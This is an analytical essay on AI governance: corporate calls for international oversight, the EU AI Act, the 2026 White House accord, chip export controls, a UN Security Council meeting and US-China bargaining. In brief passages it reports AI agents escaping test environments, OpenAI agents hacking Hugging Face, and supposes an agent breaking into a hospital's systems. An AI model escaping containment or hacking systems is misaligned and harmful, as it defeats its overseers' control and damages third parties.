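Foreign business plays only a small part in the three executives' arguments. Amodei mentions that coordinating rules between countries would make them less burdensome for industry, which is the saving written as nc − C in the test for one company. Lehane complains at length about a patchwork of American state laws. If OpenAI were making its request because of dozens of foreign rulebooks, he would probably have complained about those too.

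Any of these plans could also burden smaller rivals. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that the three companies already have the lawyers and security teams that certification would require, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Anthropic's thresholds and Hassabis's exemption for weaker models would spare most small companies, but they wouldn't help a well-funded developer of open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they have been downloaded.

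### Promises to two presidents

Sixteen AI companies agreed to eight safety commitments with the Biden administration between July 2023 and July 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as steps companies could take immediately while the government worked on regulation.

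*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checks whether 16 companies kept their promises. It divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company offered rewards to outsiders who found security flaws. A company scored a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights (a model's trained parameters) from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

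A low score is better evidence of how little an outsider could check than of a broken promise. Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights. Some signatories barely develop models, and Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The scores also don't suggest that foreign business makes companies keep or document their promises, since Apple sells almost everywhere. The six highest scores all went to members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on AI safety. Membership may have encouraged these companies to be more open, or companies that already took safety more seriously may have joined, which would be another selection effect.

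On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump signed a voluntary accord with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor, and set up a board committee to receive the reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

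Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). House Speaker Mike Johnson called it a statement of principles (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The accord has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use (NDTV Profit, 2026, *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement*). Desai (2026, *Schellman CEO*) objects to the lack of detail about auditors, though she heads a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements.

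AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion newsletter hostile to the large developers, argues that the accord they signed commits them to less than they had publicly demanded that same month. But Anthropic and OpenAI may have signed it because nothing stronger was on offer. Companies can't create a federal regulator, and earlier that day Trump had promised that he would neither limit AI development nor support calls for "guardrails". Rugaber and colleagues quote Amodei as saying at the event that "how we address those risks is still under discussion".

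The accord has since become a little firmer. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump set up a federal task force in October to study AI's risks and opportunities. On 3 December its members met the companies, which agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

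None of this places an American company under a foreign authority. The closest voluntary example is testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's *Policy* page states that the company already submits its systems to the institute, and to its American counterpart, before release. This is a real concession, because foreign officials examine an unreleased product. But the institute can't forbid Anthropic to release a model, so the arrangement remains at the third step, a voluntary pledge.

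American developers have similar arrangements with their own government. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to tests (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). In August, the leading companies accepted a wider framework for government reviews, but its terms were not public (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026).

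### How Europe binds companies from elsewhere

The EU's AI Act works without a promise from anyone. A foreign company can comply, or keep its model out of Europe.

Whether a company complies with a European law or leaves the market depends on how much it earns there. Suppose a developer makes €400 million a year in profit from selling its model in Europe, and compliance costs €60 million. It will probably comply, even if it thinks the law is foolish. A company that gives the same model away and earns only €20 million from it in Europe would do better to leave.

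European rules can also change what companies do elsewhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" and argued that it is strongest when making a separate version for Europe costs more than applying the European rule everywhere. Training a frontier model is so expensive that no developer is likely to train a second one just for Europe. If a developer makes its model safer to satisfy the European Commission, customers in Brazil will probably get the safer model too. Companies can more easily vary features by region. In 2024 Meta released a model that could handle images but withheld it from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation.

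Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. Having few European customers doesn't lower that maximum, because the percentage applies to worldwide turnover.

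### Lobbying against a law and then following it

By 2023, OpenAI's lobbying already conflicted with its public calls for international oversight. That May, two days after the company's leaders called for an international inspectorate, Altman said in London that OpenAI might have to stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days. Time magazine then published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves.

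These positions aren't strictly contradictory, because the inspectorate was for future systems far more powerful than GPT-3, and OpenAI's leaders had said weaker models shouldn't face the same burden. But OpenAI pushed for less regulation only in the case of the AI Act, which was close to becoming law, while the inspectorate was hypothetical.

European developers lobbied too, so foreign ownership doesn't explain the resistance. In late 2023 Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha argued against strict rules for the models underlying AI products, and the French, German and Italian governments adopted much of their position. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause parts of the Act for two years. The Commission refused at first, then proposed in November to delay the rules on high-risk uses, but not the main duties on general-purpose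 models.

Mistral signed the EU's code of practice within weeks of asking for the pause. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. About 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Kroet (2025). Companies that didn't sign must still obey the Act.

| Company | EU code of practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signed in full | Signed |
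| Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral | Signed in full | Not among the six signatories |
| xAI | Signed the safety and security chapter only | Signed |
| Meta | Refused | Signed |
| Nvidia | Not on the Commission's list | Signed |
| Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek | Had not signed by January 2026 | Not among the six signatories |

The European entries come mainly from the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page, and the Chinese ones from an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The table gives reason not to treat a signature as a sign of a company's character. Meta refused to sign the European code, arguing that it would restrict innovation, and then signed an American accord that carries no penalties.

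Signing the code also gives companies legal certainty that non-signatories don't get, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that has to obey the law either way may sign simply because the code is the easiest way to show compliance.

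### Do European sales explain who signed?

Total European sales are a poor explanation for which companies signed. Meta earned more than a fifth of its 2024 revenue in Europe, far more than OpenAI earned worldwide that year, yet Meta refused to sign and OpenAI signed. Apple and Nvidia also have large European businesses and have published AI models, but neither is on the Commission's list of signatories.

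What a company sells in Europe seems to matter more, because the rule can interrupt some kinds of business and not others. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI sell businesses access to AI models. A German bank that builds a service on one of those models needs documents showing that the model is lawful, and may go to a competitor if it can't get them. Meta makes its money in Europe from advertising, and it had already shown that it could withhold a model there without closing Facebook.

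xAI only partly fits this explanation, because it also sells access to its models but signed only one chapter and objected strongly to the copyright rules. Several small European signatories were following the law of their home market, so their signatures aren't evidence about foreign ties. Large developers are also too few for a proper statistical test, and nearly all the signatories outside Europe are American. A better test would compare how much each company earns in Europe from general-purpose models, but most don't publish that figure.

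### Unwelcome orders

Anthropic and OpenAI have come under scrutiny despite signing in full. Both had disclosed some of the 2026 incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments. By October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both as soon as that month.

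These cases could be the first test under the AI Act of the fifth step, obeying an unwelcome decision. They may also show how far a market-access rule reaches. The Act exempts some research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers the incidents. If they are right, the Commission might have little power over a dangerous experiment in San Francisco, even though it could control what Anthropic sells in the EU.

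Earlier cases under European privacy law suggest that compliance depends on what a company would lose. OpenAI made changes to get ChatGPT back into Italy in 2023. In June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts after the Irish regulator asked it to, and resumed about a year later. When the Italian authority asked DeepSeek in January 2025 what it did with personal data, the company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority then ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek gave its app away and published its models, so it had less to lose in Italy than OpenAI did.

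American companies have also obeyed their own government when doing so hurt them. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a government order issued on 12 June 2026, two days after Amodei called for a government power to block models. He had asked for a power that rested on outside testing and had safeguards against arbitrary decisions, so Anthropic's objection to the order did not necessarily contradict his proposal. The title of Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points to the lack of such a system. Anthropic's compliance shows that it obeys American law, but is little evidence of whether it would obey a foreign inspectorate.

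### Nvidia's fight for the Chinese market

Economic ties can also lead a company to resist the government that regulates it. Nvidia earned about $17 billion from China in the financial year that ended in January 2025, or 13% of its revenue. In April 2025 the US government began to require licences for sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits on such sales. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and supply orders it could no longer use.

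Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, campaigned against American export controls in speeches, interviews and meetings with Trump. He called the controls a failure because they had pushed China to develop its own chips. He also argued that about half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese, and that the United States should want them to build on American technology. This is a serious argument, since a government has some leverage over foreign customers who have no alternative to its companies' products, but the policy would also let Nvidia sell more chips.

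In July 2025 the government agreed to let H20 sales resume. Phenomenal World (2025) reports that the change angered security specialists, including officials from Trump's first administration, who told the commerce secretary it was "a strategic misstep". Anthropic has taken their side. Its *2028* argues for tight controls because the best chips come from American companies and Chinese developers need them.

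International reach alone can't explain these positions. In late 2025 Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia opposed the bill. Microsoft publicly supported it, and The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's cloud business had privately done so too. All three companies do business around the world, but Microsoft and Amazon buy the chips that Nvidia sells.

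Chip controls are national rules, so opposing them isn't the same as opposing international oversight. The dispute still matters for oversight because inspectors might one day use features built into chips to check where the chips are or what they are doing. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chip. Within a week Nvidia's security chief published a statement that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and shouldn't have any. Engineers have a sound reason to agree, since hackers could exploit such features. But Nvidia also had a commercial reason, since it risked losing Chinese customers if they thought Washington controlled its products. It later developed software that could confirm a chip's location, but let customers decide whether to install it.

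### When rivals agree to slow down

Companies that want to slow AI development together also face legal risk. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, claiming that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

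American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, because customers then pay more or get less. A company may decide on its own to delay a model and may say that it would like its rivals to do the same. Courts usually require more than similar public statements before they conclude that companies had an agreement. Competitors can also lobby together for a law that would restrict the whole industry. The US Supreme Court has protected such lobbying since a 1961 case between railways and lorry companies.

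Antitrust law therefore gives a worried company a good reason to ask for a binding rule, because a slowdown that the government orders carries much less legal risk than one that competitors arrange themselves. Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

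Hassabis's standards body could run into the same problem, since he suggested it might coordinate a slowdown. Federal supervision would help. According to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026), the Securities and Exchange Commission is the only federal agency with explicit legal power to delegate authority to a self-regulating body and oversee it. The law for brokers doesn't obviously extend to AI models, so Congress might have to act first.

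### Concern, advantage or cheap talk

Three explanations for the companies' calls remain plausible. Their leaders may be worried about what they are building, they may want rules that burden their rivals more, or they may be making promises they expect never to have to keep. A company can have all three motives, and its staff may not share its executives' reasons. But the explanations predict different conduct when a rule becomes expensive.

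| Situation | If the company is worried | If it wants an advantage | If the promise is cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proposed rule would cost it more than its rivals | Supports the rule, perhaps with changes | Opposes it | Supports it until it might pass |
| An outside test finds a danger, and no law prevents release | Delays the model even if rivals don't | Delays only if rivals must too | Releases the model, or disputes the test |
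| Foreign inspectors offer to treat all developers alike | Negotiates protection for its secrets and accepts | Accepts if rivals would lose more | Praises the idea and keeps asking for more study |

Some recent conduct suggests that AI companies are really worried about safety. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, the day before its president signed the accord, though no law required this. But the halt came after months of hacking incidents, when a release that went wrong would have badly hurt the company anyway. Anthropic's framework also contains terms that would hurt Anthropic. Fines would rise with worldwide revenue, the government could assign evaluators at random in important cases, and following the federal rules would not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that only wanted to shut out small competitors would have little reason to propose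 these terms, though proposing them does Anthropic no harm until Congress takes them up.

The state bills that have passed offer some evidence that AI companies want regulation to give them an advantage. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that modest bills resembling what the industry already did became law, while the strictest ones failed. Companies would want this outcome if they preferred rules that cost them little and their competitors more, but it could also mean that legislators were cautious about a new technology. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has publicly called the safety campaign an attempt to lock out competitors.

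The White House accord looks most like a promise that requires little, because it mostly describes what the companies already did. Anthropic's public support for the EU code and several state safety laws looks less like one, because those involve legal duties. Foreign ties seem to have done more to make companies comply with European law than to make them ask for an international authority.

The accord's signatories have promised to hire auditors by 31 December, and the audits could soon provide better evidence. An auditor might find that a company's controls didn't work. If the company then published the finding and held back a profitable model while its rivals released theirs, it would be hard to explain its actions as empty talk or an attempt to gain an advantage.

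## Why governments can refuse what their companies and scientists accept

On 23 September 2026, the heads of three American AI companies asked the UN Security Council for international rules for their own industry. The US government, which has a permanent seat on the Council, said at the same meeting that it wanted no new global structures for AI.

France held the Council's presidency that month and had invited Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Clément Delangue of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and the scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the Council had never before met specifically to discuss the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control.

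Amodei's most modest request, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), was for agreements narrow enough for every country to support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common standards for testing models, a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents, and ways for states to assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments. Altman asked for common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks, fast incident reporting, and secure channels for sharing newly discovered software vulnerabilities.

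OpenAI's agents had hacked Delangue's company, Hugging Face, in July. He wanted developers to be required to share full records of what their agents do. He also wanted wider use of open-source AI, so that a few companies or countries would not control the technology. In The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, he says Hugging Face had defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions.

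These were public calls, the second step of acceptance. Amodei's request for verification came closest to binding oversight. It went further than his June plan, which left each nation in full control of its own affairs. But states could verify commitments with their own experts, and none of the news reports mentions a request for an international body that could stop a project.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said on behalf of the United States that rapid progress was no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structures", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He also argued that nobody can govern a technology they don't understand, so international bodies should share good practice and help countries build their own expertise. The UN panel's finding that most countries can't assess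 the most capable models gives this argument some support. But it is an argument for waiting until governments know more, and Kratsios seems to reject global governance even then, because he also said that dialogue must not drift towards it.

He had told the Council much the same a year before, when he rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The American position had not changed, although AI agents had since escaped from test environments and the companies had started asking for rules.

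China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said every country had the right to choose its own AI technology, products and services, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the speech. He called for more open-source models, which most leading Chinese developers publish, and for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. He also invited countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body set up in Shanghai on China's initiative.

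This sounds more open to international authority than the American position, but much of it would restrict other governments. A right to choose any country's AI would count against American chip controls and American pressure on other countries to avoid Chinese models. It resembles the rules exporters like, which protect companies by limiting what states can do to them. Fu said that technology giants should submit to legal regulation and public oversight, but the reports of his speech include no offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories.

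Britain and France were more supportive. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the executives were right that preventing disaster can't be left to them, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He promised Britain would seek a single set of global safety standards when it led the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged countries to write common rules within the UN and build a global system of governance, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting. But Russia's representative wanted each state to set its own controls.

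The Council could not have turned the executives' requests into law without American consent. A binding resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, and the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto it.

### The call by 22 leaders

Two days before the meeting, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had launched a joint statement, published in English as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). According to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), its 22 signatories were the leaders of 21 countries and the president of the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list at its launch (Hindustan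 Times, 2026).

The leaders wanted developers to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They wanted governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider creating a body that would write standards, make it possible to check compliance, and convene governments once AI passed defined capability levels. *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (News, 2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

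The call is some of the best evidence that companies' warnings can influence governments abroad, because Støre said concerns from people at AI companies had prompted it. But the governments it persuaded have little authority over frontier developers. Even if Norway and Finland both ratified a treaty, that would not subject any of the three companies whose plans drew so much attention that summer to inspection.

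A missing signature is also weak evidence of opposition, since Britain and France supported international rules at the Security Council that same week. Signing was a small commitment, because the call created no agency, set no capability thresholds and imposed no legal duties.

Some critics thought the leaders had chosen the wrong approach. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil-rights group in Berlin, said a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already had, including those against hacking (cash.ch, *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) urged every country to license AI systems and shut companies out of its market if they couldn't meet basic safety requirements. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns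 against uncontrolled AI development.

National licensing has the great advantage of not needing US or Chinese agreement, though a large market such as the EU could use it far more effectively than Norway could alone.

### Bargaining abroad and at home

*Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (Robert Putnam, 1988) gives the standard account of how domestic politics limits treaties. A government bargains with other governments over a treaty's terms and, at the same time, with legislators, officials, industries and voters at home over whether they would accept those terms. Putnam called the set of agreements that would win approval at home a country's "win-set". A treaty is possible only if the win-sets of all the countries it needs overlap.

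Chief negotiators, who deal with both the domestic and international levels, also have views and political interests of their own. A president, for example, can refuse to sign a treaty that the legislature would have passed. Companies and scientists work at the domestic level, so they can lobby for an agreement but can't sign it.

Support from companies and scientists may achieve little. Suppose, for example, that a scale from 0 to 10 measures how much inspection a treaty allows. At 2, governments only notify each other of serious incidents. At 4, independent inspectors test models before release. At 6, they can also visit data centres and read training records, and at 10 they can stop a project.

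| | Levels of inspection it would accept |
|---|---|
| AI companies | 0 to 6 |
| Washington | 0 to 2 |
| Beijing | 0 to 3 |
| Other states | 4 to 10 |

If companies could sign treaties, they and the other states would probably settle between levels 4 and 6. But Washington won't go above 2 or Beijing above 3, so no level suits every government and there is no treaty. Even if the companies came to accept level 9, the governments' ranges would still not overlap. And if they persuaded Washington to accept 5, Beijing would still stop at 3.

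Smaller agreements remain possible. The United States and China could agree to notify each other of incidents (level 2). The other states could agree among themselves on level 4 or higher and require it of any company that sells in their markets. The American companies, which are willing to go up to level 6, would accept this unless their government told them not to.

The US government could refuse foreign inspectors even if an AI company accepted them. Its June order barring foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models would, as reported, have covered a foreign inspector too. Chinese companies face similar limits. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids them to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. A treaty that China had joined could override this law, but without one, even a company willing to share the data would need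 approval.

Bargaining is more complicated than the example suggests. A government might gladly accept level 6 for its rival's laboratories but only level 1 for its own. It may also claim a lower limit than it has because, as Putnam pointed out, a negotiator who can blame a stubborn legislature may get better terms.

Limits can also change, as they did in Putnam's main case. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy, and the United States agreed to let its oil prices rise to world levels. In each country, some officials already wanted the policy but had been losing the argument at home, and pressure from abroad helped them win it. If this happened with AI, the executives' support for testing standards would matter most when other governments offered Washington something in return.

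The US Senate's 1999 rejection of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is a closer parallel to binding oversight of AI. The United States had signed the treaty, which provides for a worldwide monitoring network and on-site inspections. The president supported it and thirty-two Nobel laureates in physics urged the Senate to approve it, although the directors of the American weapons laboratories were more guarded. The treaty needed the votes of two-thirds of senators present and got 48, with 51 against. The White House is now the main obstacle to an AI treaty, but a future president who favoured one would still need 67 votes if every senator took part.

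AI companies seem to have enough access to leaders. The day after the Security Council meeting, Altman was at a White House dinner attended by Donald Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Governments can hear the companies and still want something different, because a company mostly compares itself with other companies. A rule that slows all frontier developers equally may not change Anthropic's position relative to OpenAI, but the US government also has to consider how the rule would affect its lead over China. This is Hoffmann's old argument that states won't share control where a bad bargain threatens their security.

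### How dependence becomes a means of control

Economic ties could still bring governments together if each side had as much to lose from breaking them. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), explain why the stakes are often unequal. Global networks tend to run through a few central points, because banks want the payment system that other banks use and chip designers want the best factory. A government with legal power over one of these points can use that power against other governments.

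A government can exploit a cross-border network in two ways. It can use the network to gather information, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect", after an imaginary prison where guards can watch every inmate. It can also cut others off from the network, which they call the "chokepoint effect". Banks from many countries had set up SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages, to make their own business easier. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's data to trace money going to terrorists. In 2012, under pressure from Washington, the EU had SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks.

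A government can exploit a central position only if it has the laws and agencies to do so. The United States has both for chips, since its export-control office can set conditions on products that contain American technology, even when foreign companies make them.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extended this power to computing that Chinese companies use abroad. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. The rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

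The United States can use the rule as a chokepoint, by refusing licences, and could also use it as a panopticon, by collecting information from applicants. A data centre that applies for a licence presumably has to tell American officials who its customers are and how much computing they use. An international inspectorate would want much the same information, but the United States could get it through the rule without opening its own laboratories to anyone.

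Chinese developers may be under considerable pressure. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (The Washington Sun) reports that Congress was considering still stricter controls in December.

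A treaty might weaken this power. Countries that accept nuclear inspections expect access to peaceful nuclear technology in return, and China would very likely expect chips for accepting inspections of its AI. Washington would then be trading something it already controls for a promise it would have to verify. The stronger side can use interdependence as a substitute for sharing authority, though the hopeful argument treats it as a reason to share.

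The weaker side may draw a similar conclusion. A government whose chip supply Washington can cut off has a good reason to build its own chip industry before it agrees to anything else. It may also suspect that common rules would make its disadvantage permanent. Five days after the chip rule took effect, Fu told the Security Council that countries should avoid "overstretching the concept of national security" and putting up technological barriers, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). He named no country, but his complaint fits the rule closely.

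### Models and their answers

American limits on AI models affect allies as well as rivals. The June order on Anthropic's models applied to Canadians and Germans, and it could have persuaded allied governments to seek a say in how the United States controls AI or to develop their own models. Canada and Germany both joined the leaders' call three months later, though no evidence shows that the order was the reason. Another response, as Delangue's story suggests, is to use a Chinese model when American ones are too restricted.

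The dispute over distillation also centres on access to models. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions or tasks and trains its own model to produce similar answers, without needing to see the stronger model's parameters. The developer has paid for the answers, but enough of them can help it build a competing product.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service.

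Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) describes how far apart the two governments are on distillation. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July talks as a standard technique. An unnamed American official said Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. How much Chinese progress depends on distillation affects how much the United States would gain from an agreement. If that progress depends mostly on American outputs, Washington could slow it by restricting access and may see little need to negotiate. If Chinese developers would have made most of it anyway, restricting access would delay them much less.

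Distillation also makes inspection harder to negotiate. Evaluators need to ask a model many questions, including difficult ones about hacking or biology, and keep the answers. A government that thinks its rival has already copied models by collecting their answers will be reluctant to let the rival's scientists do the testing. Inspectors could work on the developer's computers and take away only their conclusions, but both governments would have to trust those conclusions.

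The dispute began with an ordinary economic tie between a supplier and its customers. The companies were trading willingly, but in this case more cross-border business has made the governments more suspicious of each other.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have nevertheless talked about AI more in the autumn of 2026 than their UN speeches suggest. Before Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September, their governments discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Arab News (*AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). After the meeting, the United States announced an official dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents, Axios reported (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026).

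The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

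The missing text matters because the two governments have put something similar in writing before. In November 2024, both stated in their accounts of a meeting in Peru that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more, since armies already use AI to choose targets, plan supplies and analyse images. Without agreed wording, nobody can say whether a commander who approves a hundred AI-chosen targets in an hour has been "involved" enough.

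An incident channel is at about 2 on the scale used above, where an agreement between Washington and Beijing was possible in the example. It requires no inspector and gives no outside body any authority, but it could still be useful. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test, a quick message might persuade Beijing that it was an accident and not an attack.

This also helps explain Kratsios's speech. The Trump administration will discuss AI risks with its main rival but won't give an international body a say. It keeps full control of a bilateral channel and can close it at any time.

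### When rivals have a reason to agree

If an uncontrollable AI system would endanger the country that built it as much as its rival, a government that wins the race may suffer along with everyone else. This is the strongest case for a deal, and it doesn't rely on trust or on ties between companies.

How persuasive this is depends on what the government believes about the risk. Let V be the value of keeping a technological lead, and w the chance of keeping it by racing. Let p be the extra chance of a catastrophe that racing creates, L the loss from that catastrophe, and K the cost of accepting inspectors, including leaked secrets. An agreement is better for the government if:

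pL > wV + K

Suppose that V is 100, L is 1,000 and K is 10. A government with a 60% chance of keeping the lead should prefer an agreement if it thinks that racing adds more than 7% to the chance of catastrophe, since 0.6 × 100 + 10 is 70, or 7% of 1,000. If it is 90% sure of keeping the lead, the threshold rises to 10%. Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", and a government that believes this has to think racing adds more risk before it will prefer an agreement.

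The numbers are invented, but they show where scientists might influence the result. Scientists can't do much about V, which is for governments to judge, but they can provide evidence about p. International scientific ties might help if they led American and Chinese advisers to similar estimates of p. The advisers would have to persuade both governments, because an agreement would probably fail if one government was frightened and the other was confident.

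Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the most detailed proposal for such a deal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They write that many experts put the chance of future AI causing human extinction at around 10%. They also estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An American government that accepted both figures would see the danger as large and its lead as short, which is when an agreement looks best.

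Their draft assumes that the United States and China don't trust each other. It would ban training that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the amount at which Anthropic's plan starts to apply. Training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ would require approval and monitoring. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to large groups of chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored site. The United States and China would be the first members of the council in charge, and each could use its own intelligence services to check on the other.

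The chip supply chain that gives Washington leverage would also make this inspection possible, because inspectors could track new chips from the few factories that make them. So dependence doesn't have to lead to unilateral control. The governments would have to decide whether to keep the supply chain as leverage over other countries or use it to enforce a common rule.

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their proposed agreement doesn't exist, and that it would require the United States to give up its lead and could expose sensitive information. The limits could also become outdated as better algorithms get more out of the same computing power. China would object because a halt might leave it permanently behind unless the terms compensated it.

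The Cold War suggests that rivals can agree to arms control and inspections with very few economic or professional ties. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at once of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon, an arrangement much like the AI incident channel. In 1987 they signed a treaty to destroy their intermediate-range missiles and let each other's inspectors visit their sites. Trade between them had been tiny compared with today's trade between the United States and China, and few of their engineers had worked together. Fear of nuclear war did more than trade to bring about these agreements.

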